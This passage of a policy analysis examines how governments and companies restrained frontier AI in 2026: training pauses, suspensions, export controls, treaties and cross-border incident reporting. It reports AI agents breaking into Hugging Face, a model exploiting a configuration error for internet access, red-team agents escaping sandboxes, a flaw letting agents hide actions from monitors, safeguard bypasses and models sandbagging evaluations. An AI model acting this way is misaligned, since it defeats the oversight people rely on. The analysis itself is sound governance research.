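England brought back a revised version of the tiers in December. *Impact of tiered restrictions in December 2020 on COVID-19 hospitalisations in England* (Zhang, Hungerford and colleagues, 2025) compared Tier 3 neighbourhoods with a weighted mix of Tier 2 neighbourhoods that had similar populations and the same earlier trend in admissions. Tier 3 areas had 17 per cent fewer COVID-19 admissions than expected from this comparison, or about 8,200 fewer people in hospital. This is better evidence than phone data because it counts patients.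 But admissions kept rising in Tier 3 areas too, and a third national lockdown followed on 6 January.

### Six measures for AI

AI regulators have no comparable estimates of how much each measure reduces risk, but the events of 2026 show who can impose the measures, how fast they work and whether anyone can undo them. The table lists the measures in order from a model's training to its sale.

| Measure | Who can impose it | How fast | Can it be undone? |
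|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | The developer, or a government with a law and a means of enforcing it | At once for a developer | Yes, at the cost of lost time |
| Restriction on internal use | Mostly the developer | About an hour for a single suspicious activity | Yes |
| Access for vetted users only | The developer, sometimes at a government's request | From the day of release | Yes, but users keep whatever they have already obtained |
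| Limit on functions | The developer | At once with an existing filter, or weeks if it has to build one | Yes |
| Suspension | The developer or, in one case, the US Department of Commerce | Within hours | Yes, if the developer hosts the model |
| Withdrawal from the EU market | The European Commission | Probably weeks or months | Yes for hosted models, but not for downloaded copies |

### Limits on training and internal use

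After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each job, and some resumed under new controls while others waited for changes, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

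OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued in the meantime.

This measure was fairly precise because it concentrated on work in which models act and use tools, and OpenAI could lift it one job at a time. But OpenAI says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays", and it estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

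Despite the repairs, a research model used a configuration error in September to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again, this time for 11 days. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the pause covered both reinforcement learning and running its frontier models internally. OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet.

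Training resumed on 1 October, without internet access. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research published weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified this. OpenAI chose when both pauses began, what they covered and when they ended. A regulator could leave the decision of when to pause to the company, which can act fastest, and require an outside check before work restarts.

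When OpenAI announced its August pause, other developers did not have to do the same. Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

A government that wanted to stop a training run would need a way to enforce its order. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose building limits into the hardware. Chips would need a licence to keep working, and large clusters would shut down automatically when they exceeded a set amount of computation. The researchers accept that much of this hardware isn't ready, so for now a government would mostly have to rely on the developer to obey.

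Restrictions on internal use can be much narrower than a halt to training. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, OpenAI (2026) describes a model it had trained for long tasks and given to a limited number of staff. The model failed in ways the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. The pause disrupted little because few people had been using the model.

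OpenAI has also set a rule for pausing individual activities. Its monitoring system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert indicates that a model may have crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. The rule is useful because staff don't have to be certain before they pause an activity, and such a small pause causes little enough disruption to be used often. However, the rule applies only to activity that the monitoring system detects.

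### Vetted users and limited functions

On 1 September OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in its safety framework. With suitable tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI had already slowed development in August under the same framework. A White House official said the company had told the administration voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

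OpenAI then planned to release the model's functions in stages. The general public would get Astra with its advanced cyber functions blocked. A small group of testers would get those functions first, followed by defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. The plan would let OpenAI offer help with ordinary work without giving every customer a tool for breaking into computers.

To block dangerous requests, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse them, added automatic filters, and set stricter limits for accounts it considers risky. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The filters still have to catch the remaining 8.5 per cent. OpenAI warns that the safeguards will sometimes stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to security.

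In June, Anthropic had similarly split one underlying model into two versions. Claude Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5's filters were deliberately set to block some requests that are probably harmless. As a result, someone who finds a small gap in the filters will usually reach only harmless material.

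The size of this safety margin is a control that a developer can adjust by degrees. A wider margin stops more attacks but, like a more sensitive trigger, gives more false alarms. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a common scale for "jailbreaks", the tricks that get around safeguards. It would score each one on four things:

- how much the trick adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
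- how little effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily people can find it.

A developer could respond to a low score by slightly changing the filter and to a very high score by switching off the affected function.

Governments have so far mostly asked for restricted access instead of ordering it. A US executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary scheme in which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release and agree on trusted partners for early access. Even with vetting, a company that cancels a user's account can't take back attack code the user has already saved.

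### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US Department of Commerce set off the most drastic measure of the year on 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, when it sent Anthropic a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad.

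The department did not order Anthropic to cut off Americans, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The company received the order at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Willison (2026), whose program was testing the connection about once a minute, lost access at 9.59 p.m., 4 hours and 38 minutes later.

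The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later said that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code exploiting one of them. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk of spreading the model. He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that this kind of letter did not need formal approval from other departments.

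On 26 June the department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and access returned the next day. Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, among other conditions.

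The suspension was fast and reversible but not precise. The problem was a gap in the filters for certain cyber requests, which an American could exploit as easily as a foreigner. The order divided users by nationality because it relied on export law, so people lost a tool they used for work unrelated to security.

Anthropic also disputes that the gap was dangerous. It says many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same attack code. If so, the suspension did little to hinder attackers, who could still use those other models. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but other laboratories could check it by repeating the tests.

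The company responded by limiting the model's functions with a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. A regulator with the power to order a temporary block on the affected functions might have provided most of the same protection on the first evening while leaving the rest of the model available.

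The legal basis was uncertain too. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. One ground for the letter was the danger that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could use the models, yet the order covered foreigners from every country. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

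Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish the technical features that concern it, so that developers know in advance what will trigger a control. Companies would also need to be able to respond in smaller steps. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require them to be able to throttle their models as well as suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

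### Withdrawal from the European market

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a clearer legal basis to act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to make the developer of a general-purpose model correct a breach of its duties. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU, the Commission can require measures to reduce that risk. It can also make the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers copies that customers already have. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

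The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. The law provides intermediate steps that American export controls lacked. But gathering evidence and holding talks will usually take much longer than the few hours it took Fable 5 to go offline. Withdrawal also applies only in the EU, so a developer could keep selling the model elsewhere.

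### Why restraint is easier before training

All these measures depend on somebody still controlling the model. Barnett argues that governments should therefore concentrate on stopping anyone from training dangerous models. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for most AI work, but a cluster of only a few can run it.

Suppose an inspector must monitor a country with one million suitable chips, and a model needs 10,000 chips to train and 8 to run. The chips could support at most 100 such training runs at once, and each would need a large building and a lot of electricity. The same chips could run 125,000 copies of the finished model.

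Deleting the model would not solve the problem. The weights of the leading open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, and developers make many copies during ordinary training. A developer might also secretly keep a copy. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, because even an honest developer can't prove to a rival country that no copy remains.

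He lists 15 developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI, and sorts them by how easily they could be reversed:

| Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Developers evade the monitoring of chips | Governments lose track of existing chips | Training methods keep improving |
| AI companies gain political influence | Chip production spreads to more places | New methods make compute thresholds useless |
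| States refuse international inspection | Developers learn to train across many small clusters | Somebody develops a catastrophically dangerous model |
| States fail to deter or punish violations | Limits on research fail | Somebody releases such a model |
| | Society comes to depend on AI | Somebody releases models that can survive without human help |
| | Power shifts between states, or a war breaks out | |

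The classification is Barnett's judgement, and some entries are debatable. For instance, political influence may be hard to remove once a company is rich. But the last column has a clear logic, since everything in it involves knowledge or software that people can copy. A government can later lift a halt on training, but if it lets someone train a model and the model spreads, it can't undo the spread.

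### The case for waiting

The main argument for waiting is that the best evidence about a model comes from testing and using it. Barnett accepts that nobody knows in advance exactly what a model will be able to do. His definition of a catastrophically dangerous model is also very broad, covering models that could substantially help to develop a harmful one and models that somebody could modify to do so. A government that applied it cautiously might ban many useful, harmless models.

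Acting too early can also waste a temporary measure. Davies and colleagues found that an earlier four-week lockdown would have saved lives until January but led to more deaths by the end of March, because more people would still have been susceptible when the lockdown ended. This finding assumes that the government would have done nothing further, which the team considered unlikely. Similarly, a pause in AI training achieves little unless people use the time to improve safeguards.

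Barnett replies that there may be no clear signal before the point of no return. An invented example shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose a planned model has a 5 per cent chance of being catastrophically dangerous, a disaster would cost 1,000 units, and cancelling the training run would cost 10. If the developer trains the model and then controls it successfully with probability q, the expected loss from waiting is:

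0.05 × (1 − q) × 1,000 = 50 × (1 − q)

This equals 10 when q is 0.8, so waiting is better than cancelling only if controls after training would work more than 80 per cent of the time.

Events in 2026 support both sides. Anthropic took two models offline within hours and OpenAI was able to halt its own work, which shows that controls after training can work when a cooperative company holds the model. But OpenAI's agents had reached outside systems before anyone stopped them, and its September incident happened after a round of repairs. None of these cases tested control over a stolen or secretly copied model, for which q would be far lower.

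Some of Barnett's proposals make sense even to people who want to wait. He recommends that governments track AI chips, build location checks into new ones, and develop ways to tell training from ordinary use. These steps have drawbacks, especially for buyers' privacy, but they would not stop anyone from training a model today, and they would keep a later halt possible.

Training can also proceed in steps. In August OpenAI held back its largest run while it used smaller ones to test its safeguards and the behaviour of its models. A regulator could require developers to get satisfactory results at one scale before moving to the next. The steps would have to be small, because a dangerous ability might appear only in the larger model.

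## Coordination between regulators, companies and countries

A precise control does little to reduce total risk if a developer can move the work to a place where nobody applies it, a problem known as leakage. To prevent leakage, regulators have to agree on what to measure, where to set the threshold, how to respond when a model crosses it, and when to end the response.

Suppose two countries promise to halt the training of models that are dangerous in cyberattacks. If one identifies these models by computation and the other by testing what they can do, each may halt models that the other allows. If they use the same test but one sets a higher threshold, developers will prefer to work in that country. Developers will also prefer a country that only asks for a report to one that orders a halt. If neither country has said when a halt ends, each may mistake the other's resumed training for a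 broken promise.

### A game in which both sides prefer to race

Even a complete agreement can fail if each side gains by breaking it. In the simplest model, countries A and B each choose once whether to restrain their AI developers or race ahead. The payoff numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
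| A races | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by restraining. A therefore races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Both race and get 1, when they could have had 3 each by restraining. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A penalty can change the result if detection is likely enough. Suppose other countries impose trade penalties worth 4 units on any country they catch racing. With a 25 per cent chance of detection, the expected penalty is 1, so racing alone still brings 4, more than the 3 from mutual restraint. With a 75 per cent chance, the expected penalty is 3, and racing alone brings only 2. Racing against a racing rival then brings −2, less than the 0 from restraint, so both countries restrain. Racing alone and mutual restraint bring the same payoff when the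 chance of detection is 50 per cent.

Great powers may have nobody above them to impose a penalty, but they can punish each other if they interact repeatedly. Suppose each round has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, so each side can expect four more on average. Both hold back until one catches the other racing, after which both race. A country that cheats once gains 2 units. If its rival notices, it loses 2 units in each later round, or 8 on average. Restraint is stable if the expected loss, which is 8 times the chance of detection, is at least as large as the gain of 2. The chance of detection must therefore be at least 25 per cent.

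The chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises with the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff were 9 units instead of 5, the gain from cheating would be 6 and the rival would need a 75 per cent chance of detecting it. If it were 12, the gain would exceed the largest possible loss, and even certain detection would not deter cheating. A government that expects one decisive breakthrough in AI sees the game this way, because it thinks the winner will not have to worry about later rounds.

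Beliefs about danger can instead encourage restraint. If both governments came to think that racing could cause a disaster even for the winner, they might value racing alone at 2. Each would then hold back if it expected the other to, but would still race if it expected the other to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable in this version, so the outcome depends on whether each side trusts the other to hold back. Talks and inspections are most useful here, because neither government wants to cheat but both fear being cheated.

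*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, argues that AI fits the harsher version. It lists five conditions for a coordination failure: several independent actors, choices that harm others, a higher payoff from racing regardless of what the others do, a better result for everyone if all hold back, and serious obstacles to enforcement. Dasdan believes AI meets all five and will be harder to coordinate than nuclear weapons were. He thinks repeated play won't help because it requires patient players, endless repetition and perfect observation.

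The calculation above suggests that imperfect observation can be enough, depending on the size of the prize. Dasdan also lists low barriers to entry among the obstacles, although training a frontier model still takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. His main empirical case is the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from dozens of drones to thousands a month within two years. This is weak evidence about what rivals at peace can agree on, because the two countries were already at war.

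The game assumes two equal players, but the United States is ahead of China, and other countries could catch up while those two restrain themselves. It treats each country as a single actor, although the companies and ministries within it want different things. It also assumes that nobody raises a false alarm. If A wrongly concludes that B has cheated, A carries out the threat that had deterred both sides from cheating, and this starts a race that neither wanted.

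### The Montreal Protocol

Three international schemes tried to change these incentives, with different results.

| | Montreal Protocol | Basel standards | International Health Regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Production and consumption of gases that damage the ozone layer | Bank capital relative to risk-weighted assets | Features of an outbreak, such as its severity and the risk of international spread |
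| Threshold | A yearly limit for each country | A minimum ratio | The judgement of the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) |
| Response | Cuts, and limits on trade with non-members | National supervisors act against the bank | Recommendations that countries may ignore |
| Condition for lifting | None, apart from exemptions for particular uses | The bank restores its capital | The head of the WHO ends the emergency; temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless extended |

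The Montreal Protocol of 1987 came closest to a common threshold and a common response. Its first members promised to halve their use of CFCs, the main gases concerned, by the end of the 1990s. The protocol also lets members tighten the limits on a listed gas without every country ratifying a new treaty. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and poorer members binds everyone. In 1990 members turned the 50 per cent cut into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for richer members. Adding a new gas requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

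An AI treaty would need a similar division, because better training methods can make a compute threshold obsolete within a year or two. Members could adjust the threshold by vote but add new kinds of restriction only through ratification.

Under the protocol, members also stopped importing CFCs from non-members, and later stopped exporting CFCs to them, unless the non-member showed that it followed the same rules. These limits made staying outside less attractive, which in the game above means a lower payoff from racing alone. Poorer members had ten more years to make the cuts, and a fund financed by richer members paid the poorer members' extra costs, which raised the payoff from restraint. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the other members had agreed to set up the fund.

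The treaty's design was only part of the reason it worked. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they were already developing substitutes that they could sell instead. Even so, some manufacturers cheated by secretly producing CFC-11 decades after the treaty took effect. A government that restrains its AI developers has no equivalent substitute to offer them, so the rewards for joining an AI agreement would have to be larger.

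Trade limits encourage restraint only when a country can escape them by showing restraint. American limits on chip sales to China look like the protocol's trade limits but create different incentives. The United States uses the chip limits to keep its technological lead, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* explains, so China has little reason to expect them to end if it restrains its own developers.

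### Common bank standards, uneven application

The Basel Committee agrees on minimum standards for bank capital, but it has no legal power over its members, which promise to write the standards into their own law. In 2012 it began sending teams of assessors to check whether they had done so.

In December 2014 the assessors found the European Union's rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. One reason was that the EU exempted many derivatives trades with companies, pension funds and governments from a capital charge meant to cover the risk that the other party's credit would weaken. The United States got a better grade, "largely compliant", though some parts of its rules were graded lower, including those on securitisation, the bundling of loans into securities. China and Switzerland had already received the top grade. Several members corrected their rules during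 the reviews, so the reviews had some effect even though the assessors had no power to punish.

Banks that follow the same rules can still report different figures. In 2013 the Committee published the results of an exercise in which 32 large banks calculated the risk of the same hypothetical portfolios. It found that differences in banks' methods could move a reported capital ratio of 10 per cent to as low as 8 per cent or as high as 12 per cent for the same loans and the same capital, although most banks were closer together.

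AI regulators could copy this exercise by giving one model to testers in several countries and comparing their results. Without such a check, two governments could adopt the same threshold for dangerous cyber capability but disagree about whether a model had crossed it.

The members also consider one another's timing when they adopt standards. The latest package was due in January 2023. In 2025 Britain postponed its version to January 2027, and the EU postponed the part on trading risks to the same date. Both cited uncertainty about what the United States would do. As in the two-country game, though in a milder form, neither wanted its banks to face stricter rules than their American competitors.

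### Emergencies that the WHO can declare but not manage

Under the International Health Regulations, countries must notify the WHO of certain outbreaks within 24 hours of assessing them. They must report even a single case of smallpox or of a new type of human influenza. The WHO's director-general can then declare an international emergency on the advice of an expert committee and recommend what countries should do. Governments decide whether to follow the recommendations.

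The Ebola outbreak in West Africa, which eventually killed more than 11,000 people, shows that even the declaration can come late. Guinea reported the disease in March 2014, but the WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August, when more than 900 people had died. The WHO advised against general travel bans, which would make it harder for health workers to reach the affected countries. Australia and Canada still stopped issuing visas to people from those countries.

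The WHO declared COVID-19 an international public health emergency on 30 January 2020, a week after its emergency committee first met and failed to agree on whether it was one. Fewer than 100 cases had been confirmed outside China. Many governments still did little until March, and the independent panel that reviewed the pandemic called February 2020 a "lost month". Others quickly restricted travel, against the WHO's advice.

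A common trigger achieved little because countries had not agreed on how to respond. Uncoordinated responses can also weaken the trigger by giving countries a reason to delay reporting. After South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other governments banned flights from southern Africa within days.

Amendments in force since September 2025 add a higher level of alarm called a "pandemic emergency". They also create a committee to help countries carry out the rules and a mechanism to coordinate funding for poorer countries. The recommendations are still not binding. The United States rejected the amendments two months before they took effect.

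### The case for different rules

When countries adopt the same rule, a mistake in it can affect all of them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many countries followed Basel standards that let banks hold little capital against highly rated mortgage securities, and banks in the United States and Europe bought large amounts of them. The legal scholar Roberta Romano argued in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014) that harmonised rules push banks towards similar strategies, so a regulatory error makes many of them fail together. She proposed letting countries depart from the Basel rules, subject to review by the others.

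AI regulation could fail in the same way. If every government relied on one capability evaluation and models learned to recognise it and underperform on it, every regulator would miss the danger. Using different tests in different countries would make this less likely.

Differences between countries' rules also let researchers compare their effects. Researchers could judge England's COVID-19 tiers partly because Wales had tried a stricter lockdown. But such comparisons work only if both places measure the result in the same way and the damage from a bad rule stays mostly in the place that adopted it. Damage from a model that can attack computers anywhere would not stay in one place. Countries therefore have good reason to share definitions, incident reports and a minimum standard for the worst risks, and to experiment with stricter measures of their own.

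### Overlapping laws in the American states

The American states are running such an experiment. At a debate in December 2026, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fiefia wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave issues like deepfakes and fraud to the states.

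The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly overlap without conflicting. Suppose a large developer discovers an incident on 1 March 2027 that meets the definitions in both California and New York and poses no immediate danger to life. New York requires a report by 4 March and California by 16 March. The company can satisfy both by preparing one report within 72 hours and sending it to each state's office. The Illinois audits that begin in 2028 will add work, but they don't require anything that the other two states forbid.

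At the same debate, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, gave examples of worse problems. He said some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. States may also define AI products differently, and small companies may leave a state when they can't afford to comply.

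The association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Those figures cover AI bills in general, and only three states have frontier laws of the kind described here. The association also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption, so the total depends almost entirely on its assumptions about growth.

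### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could preempt the state laws, meaning override them with federal law, but it has refused to do so broadly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

The Trump administration then tried without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists three attempts:

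- An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money.
- A White House framework in March 2026 asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that a law such as Colorado's AI Act is preempted where it conflicts with a federal scheme.

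None of these is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state law. They may still influence states. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May with a weaker law based on notices, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

The leading bill in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. As introduced in July, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Fiefia objected to a three-year preemption provision because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

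In November Trahan published a summary that changes this to "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would survive. This resembles the minimum standard described above, but somebody must decide which law is more protective. If the federal law required reports within five days for a broad class of incidents, and a state law required them within 24 hours for a narrow class, neither would clearly be stricter. Congress could avoid some of this difficulty by comparing laws one duty at a time.

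Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections but had not settled on an approach to AI legislation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. A Republican president can also veto what they pass. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

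### Companies and antitrust law

Companies face a similar coordination problem. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, it had no assurance that its rivals would slow down too. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators without waiting for other companies.

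ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and that Musk also endorsed the essay. According to ETV Bharat, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's decision to delay one of its own models. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised the part of the plan that a company can carry out alone. A joint limit on pace is harder, partly because it might be illegal.

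An agreement among the leading AI developers to delay their most capable models could violate American antitrust law. The Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat an agreement among competitors to limit output as illegal without weighing its benefits. A safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against one another on price and claimed that such competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

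Competition authorities have reason to be suspicious of safety agreements between companies. In 1969 the US Department of Justice accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled the case. AI developers could likewise use a safety agreement to delay an expensive safeguard or protect themselves from a new competitor.

Companies have safer ways to coordinate. They can share reports of incidents and weaknesses, or develop common tests while each decides separately how to respond. They can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan. Congress could allow a joint pause through a temporary, publicly supervised exemption. It could also require every company to stop at the same threshold, so the companies wouldn't need an agreement with one another.

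### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. The American government calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both the dialogue and the channel.

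The White House gave no date for opening the channel. It also did not say which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other, according to InfoCom's Greek report on the announcement, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). The two governments had therefore agreed to talk without setting a measure, threshold or response.

Before Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States wanted to prevent misunderstandings, share good methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and create a direct channel for serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The meeting fell short of these aims. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times'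 *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

The next day Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that this would not affect competition between the two countries. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened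 its limits on China's access to advanced chips. The presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports.

An AI incident channel between the United States and China needs domestic reporting rules to be useful. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo explains that each government would have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The United States has no national law requiring such reports. California's reports go to a state emergency office, so the federal officials on the American end of the channel might learn of an incident late, or from the company's announcement.

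Other countries have the same gap. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a mainly Chinese group of experts, examined public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Some countries may have confidential arrangements that the report missed. But if a country's companies don't know whom to tell about an incident, the country will struggle to warn a foreign government in time.

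Specialists also disagree about the threshold for notification. Triolo suggests that an AI agent's unauthorised entry into computer systems in either country could trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would have covered the Hugging Face breach if it had crossed from one country to the other, while the one Chan expects might not have.

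### When an incident should cross a border

A more detailed threshold comes from Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, which proposes eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. In simplified form, officials would ask:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, for example for military systems?
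3. Did the model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leave the developer's control, or did the developer lose control of it?
4. Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones, so that officials should assess them together?
5. Has it caused a recognised kind of harm, and is the harm severe?
6. Does containing it require other countries?
7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
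8. Did a near miss reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

If the answer to the third question is yes, the incident goes straight to escalation, even if nobody has been hurt yet. Gomez and colleagues took this rule from the WHO's list of diseases that countries must always report. The rule would cover thefts of model weights that California's definition of an incident leaves out. Less urgent incidents that reveal a wider risk lead to an alert, and officials discard the rest.

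The team tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The method worked best for sudden, serious events in which AI's role was clear, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. It worked less well for harm that builds up from small parts. At its peak, for example, the Grok chatbot produced about 6,700 sexualised or intimate images an hour without the subjects' consent. If a regulator judged each image separately, the harm might never reach the threshold, so the fourth question covers the images as a group.

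Constant harm creates a different problem, because always treating it as an international incident would mean a permanent alert. For example, OpenAI reported that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed signs associated with psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal changes instead, much as banks tolerate a normal level of fraud and investigate when losses exceed it.

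The test is limited because the team chose the incidents and applied its own criteria, and ten cases give little indication of how many false alarms officials would face in ordinary use. Some terms also need clearer definitions. The team classified an incident in which an autonomous agent acted against its intended purpose as loss of control, yet the result was only an alert. Two governments could easily disagree about whether an agent that ended up in a foreign database was out of its developer's control.

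Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that the leaders in Washington and Beijing should both hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems. But the military exclusion in the second question could remove such an incident from the process if it involved a military system, so the two governments would need a separate rule for these cases.

### When to lift a restriction

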